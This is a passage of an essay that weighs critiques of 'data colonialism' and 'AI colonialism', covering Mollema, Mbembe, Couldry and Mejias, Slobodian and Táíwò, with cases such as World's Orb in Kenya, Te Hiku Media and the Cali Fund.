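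Mollema leaves to future work the question of what AI companies should do differently in the near term. He adds that a concept should be discarded if it does not help people to intervene in the world. His own concept does not yet fully meet that standard, because it implies that companies should not build new barriers, while many of the protections people have against AI companies are barriers.

### Control and openness

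Most of the practical remedies for data colonialism protect people by controlling access to what they have, whereas disenclosure is supposed to remove barriers. The Kenyan court enforced a rule against sending personal data abroad without adequate protection. Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station, refused to give its recordings to large technology companies. The Congolese government limited its cobalt exports.

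The conflict is sharper because World and Mbembe both imagine a status that national borders do not define. World offers a proof of personhood that works in any country, whoever governs it, and its European manager said it would go to "all the parts of the world that will accept us". Mbembe would certainly reject World's method, but he wants rights that people hold as inhabitants of the Earth rather than as citizens of a state. Yet in Kenya, a nation-state protected people by enforcing one of its borders.

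Openness can also help the most powerful. Novelists and ordinary internet users put their work where anyone could read it, and AI companies collected it to train their models. If nobody owns the Earth or the world's knowledge, whoever has the most machines can take the most from it. Couldry and Mejias made a similar point by drawing a comparison with Britain's claim that Australia was "no one's land".

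Control also carries risks. A government that claims ownership of its citizens' data may use the data against them, and a government that owns copper deposits can lease them to a foreign company over the objections of people living downstream. A community that guards its knowledge has to decide who its members are, a question that colonial governments also often tried to settle.

The best way to reconcile the two ideas is to ask who made a barrier and who can open it. Mollema defines disenclosure as removing barriers that colonial domination created, which leaves room for others. Colonists who fenced off land kept the inhabitants away from something they needed. When Te Hiku Media refused a technology company, it deprived the company of nothing it had a right to, and the station can still share its recordings with people it trusts. On this reading, people need the power to refuse before they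 can meet others as equals, which is what Mbembe wants disenclosure to achieve. Including people in a database without that power does not make them part of a community.

Access-and-benefit-sharing law gives this idea a legal form. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement in force since 2014, a company that wants to use a country's genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, generally needs prior informed consent and has to agree on terms for sharing the benefits. Advocates of Indigenous data justice ask for something similar for data. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. If the two were combined, a company would need a community's permission to train a model on its language or knowledge, and would owe it a share of the earnings from the model. The community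 could grant access on its own terms instead of having to choose between secrecy and giving everything away.

A version of this already exists for data about nature. When scientists publish a plant's genetic sequence, a company may be able to use it without touching the plant, which allowed businesses to avoid the older rules. In response, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention launched the Cali Fund in 2025. The sequences stay open to everyone, but large companies that profit from them should pay a small share of their profits or revenue into the fund. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. Payment is voluntary, so the fund is a much weaker protection than a right to refuse.

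This arrangement could also avoid the problem the Kenyan court identified. World paid people at the moment it scanned them, which put pressure on their decision. Paying into a shared fund after a collective decision would put less pressure on any one person. Couldry and Mejias would still object that money makes continued collection more acceptable, but their objection is weaker against a scheme that lets a community refuse altogether than against one that only pays.

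Someone also has to speak for the people concerned. Te Hiku Media serves a community with its own institutions and a long record of looking after its language. The 350,000 Kenyans who signed up with World had little in common beyond having been scanned by an Orb, so the data protection commissioner and a few campaigning organisations acted for them. For people like these, benefit-sharing law would probably have to work through a public body, which would again give the state a role.

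In the mine's case, control and openness conflict much less. A strict limit on what a company may discharge into the Kafue restricts the company but keeps the river usable for everyone else. The farmers need that limit more than a share of the copper price. A right to breathe would be a rule of this kind, excluding polluters to protect what others share.

The remaining disagreement is about the state. In the Noema interview, Mbembe accepts the principle of subsidiarity, under which planetary institutions would handle planetary problems and local institutions local ones. He agrees that a reshaped nation-state could sit between them, so his borderless world would still have government. But he does not say who would stop a company like World in the meantime.

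## Is colonialism the right word?

The Kenyan judge who ruled against World relied on privacy law, and the Zambian farmers are suing for compensation. Neither case requires anyone to prove that a company is a coloniser. Critics of the colonial vocabulary therefore ask what it adds to plainer complaints about privacy, pollution or monopoly, and some think it does harm.

### Conquest and violence

María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argue, in Couldry and Mejias's summary, that the methods of datafication aren't colonial because they don't involve brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" would be a more accurate name than "data colonialism". Facebook, for example, didn't gain its users by force, the way Spain took the Americas.

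One of Couldry and Mejias's own comparisons shows how data colonialism differs from historical colonialism. Spanish conquerors read indigenous people a document called the *Requerimiento*, in a language they did not understand. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the superiority of the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement. *Colonised by data* (Pirogan, 2019) summarises a 2018 lecture in which Couldry compared this to accepting an app's terms of service unread. In both cases the supposed consent is not real. But a village that refused the Spanish could expect an attack, whereas someone who refuses a map app loses only the use of the app.

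Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence plays a smaller role today, but reply that colonial rulers also came to rely on other methods, such as law and "scientific" data collection. For them, the lack of violence shows only that there are many ways to dispossess people, and the core of colonialism is a claim by a few to the world's resources, whatever the methods. They overlook that colonial surveyors and judges could often work without soldiers beside them because soldiers had come first and could return.

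Couldry gave a better answer in the lecture, where he said that data colonialism doesn't need violence because it grows inside an existing capitalist order. For example, a worker may accept her employer's tracking software to keep her job. This explains the missing violence well, but it implies that she gives in because of capitalism rather than colonialism.

Mollema denies that the violence is missing, and his footnotes point to police and military uses of AI. He cites an Amnesty International report on facial recognition that Israel uses on Palestinians, and Kate Crawford's account of Palantir software at the Los Angeles police. That software learned mostly from earlier police encounters with Black and Latino residents, which already reflected ethnic profiling, so it sent officers back to the same people. Mollema's claim that Israel uses AI to monitor queer people on the dating app Grindr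 has weaker support, because the article he cites is, judging by its title, about police using the spyware Pegasus to track one activist.

The Palestinian example is the closest to colonialism in the ordinary sense, because Palestinians in the West Bank live under the military rule of a state in which they cannot vote. The people profiled by the Los Angeles police live in the city those police serve, and many of them vote there. If that case is colonial, it is because of coloniality, the racial ranking behind it.

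Mollema's reply also defends AI colonialism better than data colonialism, since the violence comes from governments using AI and not from companies collecting data. However, American immigration agencies have bought access to location records that a data broker gathered from ordinary phone apps, so agents can use a record like the commuter's to help arrest someone. The objection hardly applies to Mbembe's concept, because blockades, plantations and mines are among his main examples.

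### The history of empires

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, makes a different complaint in his essay *Digital Bandung*, published by The Ideas Letter. He is glad that critics of technology have moved on from talk of brainwashing to questions of power, land and energy. But he thinks they picture empire too simply, as a central power that crushes everyone else. Real empires tried to get the most revenue for the least expense, so they ruled through local authorities. Slobodian thinks seamless control from the centre is closer to the nation-state than to empire.

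Slobodian recommends ideas from the history of empire that critics have neglected. One is the comprador, a local intermediary who found goods for the colonisers or governed on their behalf. Couldry and Mejias mention go-betweens, such as interpreters who helped the conquerors for fear of something worse, but Slobodian replies that colonial powers relied on local partners throughout, not only at the beginning. Trade also went both ways, although on unequal terms. He argues that silver from Potosí mattered mainly because China wanted it. Internet users likewise get something they value in return, which the sociologists Kieran Healy and Marion Fourcade call a "box of delights". Slobodian asks what critics should do if people don't want to be liberated.

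The role of the comprador, or local intermediary, may strengthen the case for the word "colonial". World relied on local operators to sign people up in Kenya, and small Malagasy companies organise data work for French clients. Empires also delegated work to local people, so whether these arrangements are colonial depends partly on whom the intermediaries answer to and who can replace them. Colonialism can also involve exchange. Chinese buyers paid for Potosí's silver, but the villages that supplied the miners were forced to send them.

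Slobodian's second idea, the creole, is meant to replace the picture of users as a colonised native population. More than half of Americans own technology shares, directly or through pensions and funds, so they profit from the companies that harvest their data. He calls these people "digital creoles" because they are exploited but also benefit, and he hopes they might claim a share of the profits. This is a good point about rich countries, but the richest tenth of American households own most of the shares, and few of the Kenyans who queued at the Orb own any through an American pension fund.

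The label's history also makes it less hopeful than Slobodian suggests. He uses "creole" for settlers who intermarried with indigenous people, but Benedict Anderson, whose theory of nationalism he draws on, meant people of European descent born in the Americas. These creoles led the independence movements in the Andes, and independent Bolivia kept collecting a special tax from Indians for about half a century. Digital creoles could similarly win a better deal for themselves without improving conditions for data workers in Antananarivo.

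His third idea is counter-colonisation. Karen Hao often says that "when people rise, empires fall", but Slobodian points out that empires fall for many reasons and that nation-states are their most natural successors. The title of his essay refers to the 1955 conference of Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia. In the 1970s and 1980s, Latin American governments were among those demanding a New International Information Order, because rich countries controlled the cables, the news agencies and much of television. Slobodian sees a modern equivalent in Brazil's legal action against Elon Musk's platform X and its plans for domestic data centres.

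He says critics seldom call for digital nationalism because its best-known example is China's censored internet, and because followers of Quijano tend to think formal independence promised more than it delivered. Couldry and Mejias, however, have addressed the subject. They modelled their Non-Aligned Technologies Movement partly on the Cold War's non-aligned states, and they want governments to tax Big Tech and stop buying from it. But they warn that technological sovereignty, practised as nationalism, can be as much of a threat as data colonialism, citing Russia and Iran as examples.

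Other scholars have responded to the problem of flat history with narrower comparisons. Lim (2025), in *Anticolonial Platform Studies*, compares platforms with the East India Company in British Malaya and argues that systems for classifying people can sharpen ethnic conflict. The company is a good choice because it was a business that also governed, though Facebook, by contrast, cannot tax or imprison its users. Halpern, in *Uneven development*, accepts the link Azadeh Akbari draws between datafication and colonial history, but asks researchers to study particular colonies and archives instead of drawing broad analogies between past empires and present platforms.

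### Is capitalism enough?

Slobodian prefers to talk about class rather than empire. He points to gig workers who find one another online and build tools for dealing with platforms, and to engineers at Google and Meta who oppose their employers' military contracts. If companies collect data because it is profitable, a theory of capitalism may already explain everything the colonial theory does.

Couldry and Mejias worry that Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism" could be redescribed as surveillance capitalism in a neo-colonial setting. They defend their own concept against the same objection by arguing that capitalism can't be understood apart from colonialism. They quote the historian Sven Beckert, who says that the all-encompassing control of workers "experienced its first great success" on the cotton plantations of the American South. In their view, a theory of capitalism alone leaves out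 where its methods came from. Lawfare's review of *Data Grab* makes a related point about Zuboff, whose discussion of colonialism is limited to Britain and the United States and omits slavery.

But the origin of a method doesn't settle what it is now. A hotel chain may monitor its cleaners with techniques once used on plantations, but few people would call the hotel a colony. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian-born philosopher at Cornell University, also argues that colonialism and capitalism often conflicted. In *What, After All, Is Decolonisation?*, the first chapter of his 2022 book *Against Decolonisation*, he argues that colonial governments in Africa deliberately blocked capitalism by holding back local business owners and forbidding Africans to compete with firms from the ruling country. In his view, a former colony does not remain colonised just because it chooses capitalism.

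The word "colonial" adds to an explanation only if it leads us to expect something that the profit motive does not. Profit alone would lead advertising companies to value rich users most, and they do. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned more than ten times as much per user in the United States and Canada as in Asia and the Pacific. A colonial theory should predict patterns that are harder to explain by price, such as companies sending work along old imperial ties or testing products on formerly colonised people first.

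Data work in Madagascar fits the first prediction. French companies go there because workers speak French and charge little, and the workers speak French because France ruled the country. Capitalism explains why a company picks the cheapest suitable workers, while colonial history explains part of why those workers are suitable and cheap. Colonial history explains much less about the commuter with the map app.

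Race is the hardest part to explain by profit alone, but critics of capitalism have tried to explain it too. The sociologist Tressie Cottom uses "racial capitalism" to describe how platforms draw racial minorities into a system that goes on discriminating against them, and she doesn't discuss colonialism. Couldry and Mejias reply that Gargi Bhattacharyya, whose version of the idea Cottom uses, traces the origins of racial capitalism to the colonial pursuit of wealth. If that is right, the disagreement is mostly about which part of a shared history the name should reflect.

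Stefano Calzati rejects both options. His *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* argues, particularly about China, that datafication follows an "abstracted digital rationality", and that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as if it had a fixed essence.

Calling a practice "colonial" condemns something that calling it "capitalist" may leave out. A common complaint about capitalism is that people get too little for their work or data, and a better price would answer it. In Butt's account, part of the wrong of colonialism is denying a people self-determination, which money can't make good. Marxists also object to domination, but mainly of one class by another. The colonial complaint fits a Māori community that wants to govern its own language data much better than it fits a London commuter, who doesn't belong to a people that Google has deprived of self-government.

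A colonial wrong can also leave debts that outlast the people who committed it. Mollema cites *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022) when he says that the West must take responsibility for the ecological destruction it has caused. Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, who wrote that book, is a different philosopher from the Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò who wrote *Against Decolonisation*.

### Táíwò's case against "decolonisation"

Táíwò of Cornell wants scholars to drop most talk of decolonisation. He accepts the word in its original sense, which is turning a colony into a self-governing country. He attacks a newer sense that requires a former colony to give up every idea, institution or practice with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past". He thinks this second sense has become a catch-all that people often use to display their morality or authenticity.

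He accepts that colonialism explains some things, but asks scholars to show how it does so in each case and why that explanation is better than the alternatives. When something from the colonial period survives, they should find out whether the old coercion, inertia or the choices of the formerly colonised keep it going. A Nigerian office might use American software because a foreign lender demands it, because nobody has got round to replacing it, or because the staff compared several programs and preferred it. In the last two cases, it would be wrong to conclude from import figures that a coloniser was responsible.

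The line between coercion and choice is not always clear. Governments that offer minerals and data to AI companies do so by choice, but Hao argues that they choose from a poor position that colonialism helped to create. Táíwò's test can still be useful, because a critic applying it must say which options were missing and who removed them.

Táíwò's main worry is that the newer sense of decolonisation denies Africans agency, the capacity to make their own decisions and history. If every use of a European idea proves that colonialism continues, Africans can never use one freely. He quotes the Nigerian politician Obafemi Awolowo, who said in 1973 that "the true and real neo-colonialists" were Africans themselves, because their leaders had voluntarily accepted economic dominance from abroad. Táíwò insists that theorists should answer Awolowo, though not that Awolowo was right.

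Táíwò's favourite evidence comes from music. Jùjú, the Yorùbá genre of the bandleader King Sunny Adé, has foreign instruments at its core, including electric guitars, and Táíwò thinks it is no less African for that. Te Hiku Media's speech recognition is a similar case, since the station took a technology that largely came from elsewhere and uses it for its own language, on its own terms. The judgment against World is another, because Kenyan campaigners, officials and judges stopped an American company using a Data Protection Act that Kenya had modelled largely on European Union law.

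Mollema's paper is open to some of this criticism. He quotes the philosopher Uchenna Okeja, who calls colonisation a "conceptual adjustment program" and counts the replacement of polygamy by monogamy as part of it. Mollema then defines decolonisation partly as a return to culture and language. Táíwò lists polygyny and child marriage among the customs that Africans should reject, and says that talk of decolonising gets in the way of this because colonialism didn't create those customs. Mollema also takes from Fanon the idea of decolonisation as an ongoing project, while Táíwò thinks that for Fanon the task ended when the colonial world did.

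According to Couldry and Mejias, the sociologist Antonio Casilli had already raised a similar worry about digital technology. He warned of the "neocolonialism pitfall", the assumption that every unequal relation between countries is neo-colonial, which treats former colonies as mere victims. But he kept the vocabulary and proposed a more careful decolonial approach to digital labour.

Reviewers have suggested a similar compromise for Táíwò. African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* treats the book as a warning against a buzzword and says that other meanings of decolonisation remain possible and desirable. It says some people will find his picture of the movement a caricature, though the reviewer has met people who say Africans should give up "English" names. Another review, titled *Against Decolonisation* like the book, says it is hardly debatable that unequal power has persisted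 since independence, but asks whether criticising it is enough to help former colonies.

Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, the historian whom Mollema follows, defends the wider meaning. In *Why decolonisation matters more than ever* (2025), he calls decolonisation an "unfinished liberation project" and stresses its long history of struggle. Yet he shares some of Táíwò's concern, and told Duncan Omanga in 2019 that decolonisation risked becoming a buzzword once everyone embraced it.

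The objection applies less obviously to Mbembe, who wants people to open themselves to others and opposes fixed ideas of African identity. It applies to him mainly because his idea of government by capture leaves little room for the decisions of the people captured.

### Merging colonialism with coloniality

Mollema relies on Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who uses broader terms than Butt, when he says that colonialism and coloniality "refer to the same situation". In Omanga's interview with him, *Decolonization, Decoloniality, and the Future of African Studies*, Ndlovu-Gatsheni separates colonisation from colonialism. Colonisation is an event with dates, in which outsiders conquer and administer a people until the people push them out. Colonialism is the power structure that the event sets up, and it can continue in minds, languages and institutions after the administrators have left. Colonialism in this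 sense includes most of what Quijano calls coloniality, so it makes sense to say that the two coincide.

Mollema, however, begins his paper with Butt's narrower definition. Anyone who accepts that definition and then merges the terms no longer has a word for what ended in the Congo in 1960 or in Kenya in 1963. Táíwò insists that "'flag independence' is still independence", and he uses Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader, to show that what persists after independence can differ from colonialism. In Táíwò's reading, Nkrumah coined "neocolonialism" for attempts to undermine a people's control over its affairs, whereas colonialism had removed that control altogether. The Congo's cobalt quotas and the ruling against World are hard to describe without this distinction, because both depended on powers that these countries gained at independence.

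Merging the terms also hides differences between colonies. Quijano's theory grew out of Latin America, where colonisers tried to replace native beliefs with their own. A text from MISR, the Makerere Institute of Social Research in Uganda, discusses the South African scholar Suren Pillay's objection that much of Africa was colonised differently. There the British governed by indirect rule, which sorted Africans into "native" groups and fixed the differences between them in law, rather than trying to turn them into Europeans. Independent states inherited these divisions.

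AI systems can cause harm in either way. A model that presents Western customs as normal resembles the Spanish missionary, while a system that assigns people to fixed categories and treats each category differently resembles the British district officer. The usual decolonial criticism of false universalism fits the first kind of harm but tends to miss the second. A designer who responded to that criticism by giving every ethnic group its own version of a service might repeat the second kind.

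Mollema has some reasons for treating colonialism as ongoing. Slobodian counts seventeen territories that are still officially "non-self-governing", and for indigenous peoples in Canada or New Zealand the settlers never left. In those places, "colonialism" can be an accurate word for the present. But these examples don't show that colonialism has continued without a break everywhere, and Mollema's remark about the sixteenth century covers countries in very different situations.

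### Describing, explaining and condemning

People call a practice "colonial" to describe it, to explain it or to condemn it, and an objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others.

The violence objection is mainly about whether "colonialism" is an accurate description. If colonialism requires conquest, neither a map app nor a chatbot is colonial, whatever its effects. If Couldry and Mejias's four components are enough, both may be, along with some ordinary businesses. Slobodian's history also bears on accuracy, and it gives critics reason to look for intermediaries and divided loyalties as well as conquerors. Merging colonialism with coloniality makes the description less precise, because readers can no longer tell whether a foreign power rules or an old colonial hierarchy survives.

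The argument from capitalism, like most of Táíwò's, is about causes. Someone who holds either view can accept that a mine looks like its colonial predecessor and still ask what caused the resemblance. In Zambia, a colonial cause is documented, because Cecil Rhodes's company held the mineral rights until independence. Such a cause is much harder to document for data collection in London.

None of the objections shows that the practices are harmless, so people can condemn them without calling them colonial. Slobodian accepts that "empire" can mobilise people against polluting data centres or cobalt mining, even if it adds little to the analysis. The word has this effect because people remember what colonisers did, which is also a reason to use it carefully. Couldry and Mejias mention that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, criticised the habit of calling "every bad thing by the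 name of slavery". The same caution applies to colonialism. A company compared to the conquistadors can truthfully answer that it has conquered nobody, and may avoid the harder question of whether people could refuse.
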